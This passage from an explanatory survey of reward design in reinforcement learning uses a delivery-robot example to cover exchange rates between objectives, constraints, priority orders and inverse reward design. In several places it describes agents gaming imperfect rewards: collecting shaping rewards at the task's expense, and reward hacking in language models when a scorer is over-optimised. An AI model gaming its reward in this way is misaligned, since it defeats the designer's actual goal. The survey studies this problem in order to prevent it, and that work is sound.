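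Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the crash rates of American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied those rates by 37 to estimate the rates for drunk drivers of the same age. Even under LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still score as well as a parked car. Since the law forbids drunk driving but lets 16-year-olds drive, they treat the crash rates of drunk and sober teenagers as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts.

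The comparison with human drivers is imprecise because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, and a kilometre of intersections or crowded streets is more dangerous than an average kilometre. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the seven reward functions that failed was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and trip lengths, but most of the seven failures are too large to depend on those details.

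The audit covers research papers published by 2021 and provides little information about the cars companies now put on the road. Knox's 2024 lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, present the same nine results and add no newer reward functions.

### Does a realistic penalty stop the agent from moving?

One objection to large penalties is that they could prevent an agent from learning. An untrained car crashes often, so with a realistic penalty for crashing it may correctly learn not to drive yet. If it then stays parked, it won't get the practice it needs to become safer.

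The delivery robot could have this problem too. Suppose its collision weight is w = 200 and the penalty for failing to deliver a parcel is 60 minutes. A trip by the direct route returns −10 if it is safe and −210 if there is a collision, so leaving the dock is worthwhile only if the collision probability is below 25%. If an untrained robot collides on 40% of its trips, its expected return is −10 − 0.4 × 200 = −90, which is worse than the −60 for staying in the dock. With w = 100, the expected return would be −50, and the robot would go out and practise.

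Knox and colleagues argue that the penalty needed to get an agent moving depends on its current skill. A robot that collides on 60% of its trips would need a weight below 83, while one that collides on 4% would leave the dock at any weight below 1,250. The right trade-off for the finished robot doesn't depend on how often it collided at the beginning, so getting it to move early on isn't a good reason to keep the weight at 100.

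They suggest starting with a fairly good policy or temporarily using a lower penalty. For example, the designer could train the robot with w = 100 until it collides on fewer than 25% of its trips, then raise the weight to its true value of 200. MacGlashan and colleagues did something similar when they gradually raised their two-legged robot's penalty for falling. Because training ends with the true penalty, the robot still learns the trade-off the designer wants.

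This works only if the designer keeps the true reward separate from the temporary aids. In the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, at least 13 of the 19 reward functions included shaping rewards, which are aids such as points for staying in the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Eight of the ten papers they studied in detail used shaping rewards, and none of the eight described them separately from the true reward. Unless the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it adds exchange rates of its own. For example, a car that is penalised for changing lanes gives up some safety when it stays near an erratic driver to avoid the penalty.

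Knox recommends plotting the true return and the return with shaping separately during training. If the return with shaping keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task.

Training can also change a realistic penalty without the designer noticing. Some algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Knox gives the example of a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1,000,000 for a collision. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the collision penalty only as large as the reward for a successful trip. If parking has a reward of 0, the agent would then choose to drive even if it crashed on almost half of its trips.

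Discounting also affects the trade-offs, though less obviously. Cars in these simulators often choose an action every 0.1 seconds, and a common discount factor is 0.99 per step. At that rate, a reward loses 90% of its value if it is 23 seconds away and more than 99.7% if it is a minute away. A crash penalty of 500,000 would count as only about 1,200 in a decision made a minute before the crash. Knox therefore recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has an end, and treating the discount factor in the learning algorithm as a separate choice. Knox and colleagues also left discounting out of their audit, although nearly all the papers used it in training. The trade-offs those cars learned may therefore differ from the ones in the table.

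### Tuning weights until the behaviour looks right

Designers seldom calculate exchange rates in this way. The eight driving teams mentioned at the start all relied on trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom did the same.

If the designer of the delivery robot raises w until the robot takes the detour, the final value could be anywhere from 167 to 1,000. The designer could not tell from the robot's behaviour that 900 was too high until the robot worked in another building, where it might take a much longer route to avoid a small risk.

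The tuned weight may also compensate for a peculiarity of the training method. For example, when Liu and colleagues' method compares the direct route and the detour in pairs, the robot switches to the detour at a weight of 33 instead of 167. A designer using this method might be satisfied with w = 50, where the robot takes the detour. But if a colleague later used the same reward function in a planner that minimises the actual cost, the robot would take the direct route, which has a cost of 12 minutes compared with 15.5 for the detour.

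Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They tested it in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

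Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual goal. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, so how well a reward function worked with one setting said little about how well it would work with another. The correlation may be low partly because they measured performance by adding up the results over all of training. A reward function could drop in the ranking because agents learned from it more slowly, even if they ended up behaving just as well.

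They also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward function for this game. Sixteen of them (53%) wrote one whose best policy failed to achieve the goal in at least some layouts, usually when the food was far from the water.

The most common cause, found in 83% of participants, was ranking the four situations from best to worst and giving each a number without considering how the numbers would add up over 200 steps. One participant chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward function, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that is hungry but not thirsty for all 200 steps collects 60 points. One that spends 50 steps neither hungry nor thirsty, 75 only hungry and 75 both collects −2.5, although only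 this agent achieves any of the goal. CIRL's reward for speed has the same problem, because it looks small next to the crash penalty but adds up over a trip. Comparing the returns of two complete runs, as in the parked-car test, would have revealed both mistakes.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward functions, but the criterion for overfitting was loose. A participant met it if any reward function they had tried earlier did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, or only 4 steps per 200-step run. Some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, an agent trained on a participant's earlier reward function avoided hunger for about 28 steps per run, compared with 0.2 for the final one.

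Watching an agent can still help a designer. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for adjusting separate shaping rewards and for discovering outcomes the designer had forgotten. For example, if the delivery robot scratches the walls, the designer may realise that damage should be an objective. The designer should then decide how many minutes avoiding a scratch is worth, instead of raising the penalty until the scratches stop.

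In his slides, Knox outlines a procedure like this but says there is no established best practice yet. The designer chooses the few outcomes that distinguish success from failure, and for each one finds a per-step reward that adds up to that outcome over the whole trip. For example, −1 per minute adds up to the negative of the travel time. The designer then combines the outcomes in a weighted sum and adjusts the weights until the sum ranks possible results, including gambles, the way the designer would. This bases the weights on judgements about outcomes rather than on the behaviour of one trained agent.

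### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

Comparing one pair of trips can show that a reward function is wrong, but not how often it agrees with the person it is meant to serve. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which is better in each of several pairs of trips or gambles, and the designer calculates which has the higher expected return. The score is

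(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and Y those that are tied only for the person. Without ties, the score is simply (P − Q)/(P + Q). It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

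In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward function agrees with this person on the other five of the six possible pairs, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That score may look fairly good even though the reward function accepts a 10% risk of crashing, because every disagreement counts equally.

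In the delivery robot example, the test's result depends heavily on which pairs of routes are compared. Suppose the user's own rate is 200 minutes per collision, so they prefer the detour to the direct route and the direct route to the long way. The table compares this ranking with those implied by four weights.

| w | Ranking of routes, best first | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Direct, detour, long way | 0.33 |
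| 300 | Detour, direct, long way | 1 |
| 500 | Detour, long way, direct | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | Long way, detour, direct | −0.33 |

A reward function can get a perfect score of 1 with the wrong exchange rate, because any weight between 167 and 375 gives the user's ranking. The robots with w = 500 and w = 100 also get equal scores, although only the first takes the route the user wants.

If the user compared single trips with known outcomes, the score would contain even less information. Every weight above 15 ranks such trips in the same order, as an earlier section showed, so weights of 100 and 2,000 would both score 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a follow-up paper, defines the coefficient using pairs of trajectories, which are single courses of events. Muslimani and colleagues' original version also allows comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories,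 which a designer needs to test how a reward function weighs risk.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, along with an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, and had to pick the function that better matched the expert's preferences. Without the score, they picked the one that produced better agents 65% of the time. With the score, they did so 93% of the time, and with both the score and a chart of the rankings, they did so 95% of the time. They also rated their workload lower with the score, at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.2 without it.

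The score may be less useful in practice than it was in the experiment. The "expert" was the game's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to judge the agents, so the ranking contained no human errors. Participants also chose between two finished reward functions instead of writing one. Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 runs were highly correlated with scores from 1,200, but in a game where every run involves both hunger and thirst. Twelve trips by the delivery robot would probably include no collisions, so the designer would have to add some deliberately.

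### Checking reward functions learned from data

Designers can also train a reward function on demonstrations or comparisons. If the result is a neural network, a person can't read its weights as exchange rates. Knox and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to judge a learned reward function without already knowing the right one. They suggest applying the same tests, which need only the returns of chosen trips.

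An engineer could find a learned exchange rate by changing one objective at a time. Suppose the delivery robot's learned reward function gives −20 to a safe trip of 10 minutes, −22 to the same trip with a one-minute wait and −420 to the same trip with a collision. Each minute of waiting lowers the return by 2 points and a collision lowers it by 400, so the exchange rate is 200 minutes per collision. The engineer could also change the floor from tiles to carpet. If that raised the return, the network would have made the same mistake as the robot that learned to stay on carpet.

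Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), automated the search for such pairs. Their program takes part of a recorded run, finds an alternative that starts in the same situation but continues differently, and shows the user both versions with their rewards. In their example, a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving. The user might guess that the reward function penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane. Another pair, in which the car swerves away from that lane, could help the user tell which explanation is right.

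The program chooses pairs by a weighted sum of six criteria:

- The two versions receive very different rewards.
- They are otherwise similar.
- They differ from pairs the user has already seen.
- They begin at a moment when the agent strongly favours some actions over others.
- The alternative is one that an agent trained on this reward might plausibly choose.
- Both versions are short.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations and generated pairs to explain it. In place of human users, they trained a second neural network on 800 of these pairs and had it predict the rewards of new ones. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. The correlation was much lower with randomly chosen pairs, so the search found more informative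 examples.

Pairs with large differences in reward helped the second network most. A person trying to learn how much of one objective the agent would give up for another may need pairs with small differences instead, because a pair that differs in time, collisions and floor type at once doesn't show what each contributes. The study didn't test this, as it included no human users and only one learned reward function.

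The method would also need to change before it could measure the penalty for time. It averages the reward per step so that long and short runs are comparable. If the delivery robot loses 1 point per minute, safe trips of 10 and 25 minutes both average −1 per minute, and the user would see no reason to prefer the shorter one. Showing the total reward for each trip would solve this, provided that both trips start and end in the same situation, so that any shaping rewards cancel out.

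## Constraints, priorities and uncertain weights as alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

The tests in the previous section help a designer choose weights, but for some tasks no weights are right. Suppose the delivery robot's building has a fourth route through the lobby that takes 13 minutes and has a 0.03 probability of collision. This route is safer than the direct route and faster than the other two, so it is Pareto-optimal.

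A weighted sum never selects the lobby, because w would have to be above 300 for the lobby to beat the direct route (13 + 0.03w < 10 + 0.04w) and below 100 for it to beat the detour (13 + 0.03w < 15 + 0.01w). The lobby comes closest at w = 167, where its weighted sum is 18 minutes and the other two routes are each at 16.7.

A robot could still have a good reason to use the lobby. If the building's owner allows a collision probability of at most 0.03 and the robot must commit to one route, the lobby is the fastest route permitted. An observer who assumed a weighted sum would infer from this choice that w is at least 300 and at most 100, which is impossible. The inference fails because the robot is obeying a limit on collision risk, not trading risk against time at a fixed rate.

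The lobby loses its advantage if the robot may choose at random. A robot that, at random, takes the direct route on two-thirds of its trips and the detour on the rest also has an average collision probability of 0.03, but its average trip takes only 11.7 minutes. Random choice fills the gaps between routes, so every Pareto-optimal combination of averages is among the best for some w. The gaps still matter for agents that have to follow a fixed plan, such as Sukkerd and colleagues' robot, whose planner rules out random choice.

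Designers who want a range of trade-offs often still use weighted sums and vary the weights. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weight so that the solutions are evenly spaced along the Pareto front, which is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. It also describes an older standard method, Optimistic Linear Support, which chooses each new weight from the solutions found so far. For the delivery robot, this method would first try a very low and a very high w, finding the direct route and the long way. It would then try w = 375, where those two routes tie, and find the detour. Further tries at 167 and 1,000 would find nothing new, so the method would stop without finding the lobby.

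*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the same criticism of fixed weights in training language models, and adjusts the weights during training. It reports results that are at least as good as those from fixed weights on every objective and better on at least one, after fewer training steps. Such results also score higher on any weighted sum with positive weights, so training with fixed weights had not found the best solution for the weighted sum it was meant to maximize. The experiments show that changing the weights can help training, but not that it reaches outcomes like the lobby.

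### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study a large class of tasks in which a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several objectives. They prove that if no weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking as the rule, then no other single reward function does either.

The theorem applies only when the reward for a step depends on just the current situation and action, and when the reward function must rank all policies correctly, including those that choose actions at random. Skalse and Abate require a correct ranking of all policies because training seldom finds the best one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

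Without the second condition, the problem becomes trivial. A designer could make the lobby the best route by giving a reward of 0 for taking it and −1 for anything else. But the designer would have to know the answer beforehand, and the reward would be useless in another building.

The lobby also shows why the full ranking is harder to reproduce. A robot with a limit of 0.03 ranks the lobby above the detour, because the lobby is faster, and above the direct route, which breaks the limit. It ranks the random mixture of the detour and the direct route highest, at 11.7 minutes. Under a single reward, a mixture's expected return is an average of its routes' returns, so if the lobby beats both routes, it must also beat any mixture of them. No reward function can therefore produce this robot's ranking.

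The general proof represents each policy as a list of how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so every return is a linear function of the list. If two policies have the same return on every objective, the rule treats them as equal, so the single reward must give them equal returns too. Skalse and Abate show that the possible lists leave room to move in every relevant direction, so any change to a list that preserves all the objectives' returns must also preserve the single reward's return. A linear function with this property is always a weighted sum of the objectives.

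They then apply the theorem to four common rules:

| Rule for ranking policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Strict priority order | Only if no lower objective adds anything to the highest one that matters |
| Judge a policy by its worst objective | Only if the same objective is always the worst |
| Count how many objectives reach a set threshold | Only if no threshold separates any two policies |
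| Maximise one objective subject to a limit on another | Only if the two rank all policies alike, or all policies are on the same side of the limit |

A similar result covers risk. Most people would prefer $900,000 for certain to a 50% chance of $2 million. Economists explain this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of the amount. The certain sum then has a utility of 949, and the gamble has an average utility of 707. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer can't convert a reward function in the same way, for example so that the new return of every course of events is the logarithm of the old one. The designer can only rescale the return and add a constant.

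Courses of events with only two kinds of step, waiting and driving, show where the 0.5 comes from. With a discount factor of 0.5, the steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Choosing which steps are waits can make the discounted amount of waiting equal any number from 0 to 2, just as binary digits can represent any number. Because there are no gaps, two reward functions that rank all these courses alike must agree about which ones tie, which leaves only the scale and the constant free. A smaller discount factor would leave gaps, and Skalse and Abate don't know whether the result still holds in that case.

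The risk theorem covers every conceivable sequence of steps, including ones that can't happen in a given building. If only one sequence of steps can lead to each situation, a designer who knows the surroundings in detail can build any attitude to risk into the reward function. But that reward function would not have the same effect elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate also identify tasks that depend on what the agent could do, such as a robot always being able to return to its dock. A designer can write a reward for this task in one known building by listing the places from which the robot can get back. But no single ordinary reward function expresses the task in every building.

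### The case for a single reward

The opposing view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over courses of events, and prove that a single step-by-step reward can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

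**Completeness** requires that, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who calls two routes incomparable, as Drago and colleagues allow, violates this axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals with incomparable values. An agent at a junction still has to act, but its choice needn't mean that it considers one option at least as good as the other.

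**Transitivity** means that if the agent prefers the detour to the direct route and the direct route to the long way, it also prefers the detour to the long way. Few people dispute this for a machine's goals.

**Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. A limit on average risk can violate this. With a limit of 0.02, the robot prefers the long way to the direct route. Now suppose a coin toss sends it the long way on half its trips, so its choice affects only the other half. If it chooses the direct route for those, its average collision probability is exactly 0.02, which the limit allows, and its average time is 17.5 minutes instead of 25, so it now prefers the direct route.

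**Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a safe 10-minute trip, B a safe 25-minute trip and C a 10-minute trip with a collision. At w = 500, the robot is indifferent between B and the gamble when the gamble has a 3% chance of a collision, because 0.03 × 500 = 15 minutes. This indifference point defines the exchange rate. A robot with a strict priority on safety has no such point, since it rejects the gamble at any chance of collision above zero and accepts it at zero.

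Without discounting, the **temporal indifference** axiom means that an extra step makes the same difference whatever follows it. For example, a one-minute wait must be as bad before a 10-minute trip as before a 15-minute one. A robot with a 15-minute deadline violates the axiom, because the wait makes only the longer trip late. In an example about risk from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce this behaviour.

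Letting the reward depend on more information often solves this last problem. A designer can give the deadline robot a clock and the other agent a record of its earlier reward. But a priority order still violates continuity, because the extra information doesn't supply the missing indifference point.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's, because the tasks that a single reward can't express all break at least one axiom. The disagreement is about whether a sensible goal may break an axiom. For a goal that includes a limit, the answer depends on the limit's purpose. A person standing in the corridor gains nothing from the robot's safe trips on other days, so it seems odd to allow a risky trip because of them. But a company whose insurer tolerates a certain number of collisions per year does care about the average.

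*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, may give inadequate results unless the agent's preferences satisfy axioms of this kind. The observer who inferred that w was both above 300 and below 100 had this problem.

### Limits and their prices

In a constrained problem, the designer minimises one objective subject to limits on others. Suppose the delivery robot may choose between routes at random, and must minimise its average time while keeping its expected number of collisions per trip to at most 0.02. It should then take the direct route on a third of its trips and the detour on the rest. This gives 0.04/3 + 2 × 0.01/3 = 0.02 expected collisions per trip and an average time of 13.3 minutes.

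The limit implies an exchange rate between time and collisions, which is the time the robot would save if the designer relaxed the limit slightly, divided by the extra collisions. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.021 would let the robot take the direct route instead of the detour on one more trip in 30, saving an average of 5/30, or about 0.167, minutes per trip. Dividing 0.167 by 0.001 gives 167 minutes per collision. Mathematicians call this rate a Lagrange multiplier.

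| Limit on expected collisions | Best mixture of routes | Average minutes | Price in minutes per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Direct | 10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | One third direct, two thirds detour | 13.3 | 167 |
| 0.01 | Detour | 15 | 167 to loosen, 1,000 to tighten |
| 0.005 | Half detour, half long way | 20 | 1,000 |

These prices are the robot's indifference points from the weighted sum, so one could try to replace the limit with the right weight. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, explains that if the problem is convex (roughly, if it has no gaps like the one at the lobby), the solution to the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum at the right weight. But other solutions may minimise it too. At w = 167, the direct route, the detour and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 16.7 minutes, so the robot might take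 the direct route every time, at twice the permitted risk. The paper adds that deep learning problems are seldom convex, and that designers seldom know the right weight in advance.

Many constrained training methods adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is well within it. For the delivery robot, the weight would settle near 167 and the robot would keep switching between the direct route and the detour. The robot's average over all of training could meet the limit even if the final policy always took the direct route, so an engineer should check the final policy itself.

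A weight and a limit lead to different behavior when conditions change. Suppose the detour closes. A robot with w = 200 switches to the direct route, because the weighted sum is 18 minutes for that route and 25 for the long way, and its collision probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04. A robot with a limit of 0.02 divides its trips equally between the direct route and the long way. Its risk stays at 0.02, but its exchange rate rises from 167 to 375 minutes per collision. A weight fixes the exchange rate and lets the risk vary, while a limit does the reverse. A weight is the better choice if the designer knows how bad each collision is, and a limit is better if the designer knows how much total risk is acceptable. An exchange rate inferred from a robot with a limit in one building may therefore be wrong in the next.

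Under an average limit, how the robot behaves at one starting point can depend on its trips from another. Suppose half of its trips begin at a second dock from which every route is safe. The robot can then take the direct route on every trip from the first dock and still average 0.02. If the second dock closes, it can no longer do this, although nothing has changed at the first. The designer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each dock, but then the robot can't save time by using one dock's unused allowance at the other.

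### Priority orders

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, uses lower objectives only to break exact ties. It has a basis in expected-utility theory. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can be represented by a list of numbers compared in order of priority.

Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that two numbers are enough if the designer adds an axiom called Safety First, which requires any gamble with a nonzero chance of a particular unsafe outcome to be worse than any gamble with no chance of it. If the other axioms hold and continuity applies among the safe outcomes, the agent compares gambles first by the probability of staying safe and then, if those are equal, by expected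 reward.

They also extend the result to tasks with many steps, and find that priority orders are in some ways easier to work with than limits. Under mild conditions, at least one policy that doesn't choose at random is best from every starting point. A robot with a safety priority therefore doesn't have to change its behaviour at one dock because another has closed.

The disadvantage is that a tiny gain on the first objective outweighs any loss on the second. A policy that takes the direct route on 24% of trips and the long way on the rest has a collision probability of 0.0096 and takes 21.4 minutes on average, compared with 0.01 and 15 minutes for the detour. A robot that puts safety first prefers this mixture, so it accepts 6.4 extra minutes to reduce the collision probability by 0.0004, a rate of 16,000 minutes per collision avoided. If the mixture used the direct route on 24.9% of trips,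 the rate would be almost 157,000. The rate has no upper bound, so no fixed weight can reproduce the robot's ranking.

This robot makes deliveries only because the long way has no risk of collision. If even that route had a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, the robot would never leave its dock. A limit of 0.001 on the chance of a collision would let it make deliveries.

Learning creates another problem, because a robot that estimates risks from experience will almost never find an exact tie. If two routes both have a true collision probability of 0.01 but the robot estimates 0.0100 and 0.0101, it takes the first even if that route is an hour longer. Random error in the safety estimates then determines how long its trips are. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 method by Wray and others that allows some slack on each objective. With a slack of 0.01 on collision probability, the robot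 would treat the shorter route as safe enough and take it. The priority order then works much like a limit on how much riskier a route can be than the safest one available.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that priority orders are appropriate only when objectives can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice. They suggest using priority orders for purposes such as keeping an AI system inside a closed test environment. They don't propose new algorithms, and they say that optimising with priorities is still challenging.

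Limits and weights can also work in sequence. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fixed rules fail in ambiguous or new situations, while a single reward hides the trade-offs between values. Their proposed system first removes any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A second component then chooses between a policy trained for good outcomes and one trained for stable habits, such as honesty. The framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments. For the delivery robot, a simple version would exclude routes with a collision probability above 0.02 and apply a weighted sum to the rest, so the designer would have to choose both a limit and a weight.

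### Treating the written reward as evidence

Weights, limits and priorities all leave the designer to specify the right numbers. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers make mistakes. In its example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function doesn't cover lava. If the robot meets lava and takes the reward literally, it has no reason to go around.

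Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the one Alice intended. It assumes that she tends to write reward functions that work well in the environment she had in mind:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × expected true return).

The return here is what Alice would really get, by her true weights, from a robot that follows the written ones in that environment. The higher β is, the fewer mistakes the robot expects her to make. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any set of true weights θ:

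P(θ | written weights) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β × θ · μ) / Z(θ).

P(θ) is the robot's prior probability for θ, and μ is the list of expected totals that the written reward produces in the original environment. Z(θ) sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice might have written. Without this sum, the robot would favour weights that give every behaviour a high return.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer considers only the weights 100, 200 and 2,000 for the original three routes, which lead to the direct route, the detour and the long way respectively, and writes w = 200. Let β be 0.5 per minute, and suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to four possible true values of the weight.

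| True w | Probability that the designer writes 200 | Probability of this w after the robot reads 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 15% |
| 200 | 62% | 34% |
| 500 | 92% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The robot assigns a higher probability to 500 than to the number the designer wrote. If the true rate is 500, the detour is better than the other routes by at least 5 minutes, so the designer would rarely write a weight that leads to another route. If the true rate is 200, the direct route is only 1 minute worse, and she might easily have written 100. The method uses only the behaviour that the written weight produces, not the number itself. This is reasonable if the designer tuned w by trial and error, but it wastes information if she carefully calculated w from how bad a collision would be.

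The same reasoning applies to lava. Alice's original environment contains none, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. Her reward function therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

Calculating Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of reward functions. The other replaces Z with a term from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces.

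Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot handles its uncertainty by sampling sets of weights and choosing the path with the best worst-case reward across them. Lazzati and Metelli give similar advice to an engineer who knows only a range of rates. Maximising the expected reward would be the same as using the average weights, which ignores how uncertain they are. The worst-case method worked much better when the robot took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole path, probably because different sampled weights can then be the worst for different kinds of terrain.

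They tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. In one version, the robot had a lava detector, but the training maps gave no evidence about its weight. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but in the test maps one gave lava the same reading as the target and the other gave it the same reading as grass. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings per square. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava.

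Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, in all these settings. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw readings that matched behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that sum. The experiments involved no human designers, and in the simpler versions the researchers picked the written reward at random. The results therefore show that the method can handle a missing penalty, but not how well its model describes people's mistakes.

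That model assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the written reward works fairly well in the environment the designer had in mind. In Booth and colleagues' study, more than half of the participants wrote a reward function whose best policy failed in some layouts of a simple game. If a designer's reward function made an agent drink forever, the method would infer that the designer probably wanted that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model systematic errors. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, so the method can't recover a limit or a strict priority.

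Recent work applies the idea of an imperfect written reward to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which cites inverse reward design, presents a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining these models' objectives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which also cites inverse reward design, studies methods that use a reward to improve a trained model's answers, for example by generating several and keeping the one with the highest score. Optimizing an imperfect reward too strongly eventually makes the answers worse. The paper hedges against this with an algorithm that calibrates how strongly to optimize, which reduces the damage without inferring the intended reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown to the agent, on the grounds that it is too complex to write down exactly.

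A drawback of planning for the worst case, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions. In the delivery example, the robot is mainly unsure whether the true rate is 200 or 500. It could ask whether she would prefer the detour or a safe trip of 18 minutes. These options tie at a rate of 300, so her answer would rule out either 200 or 500.
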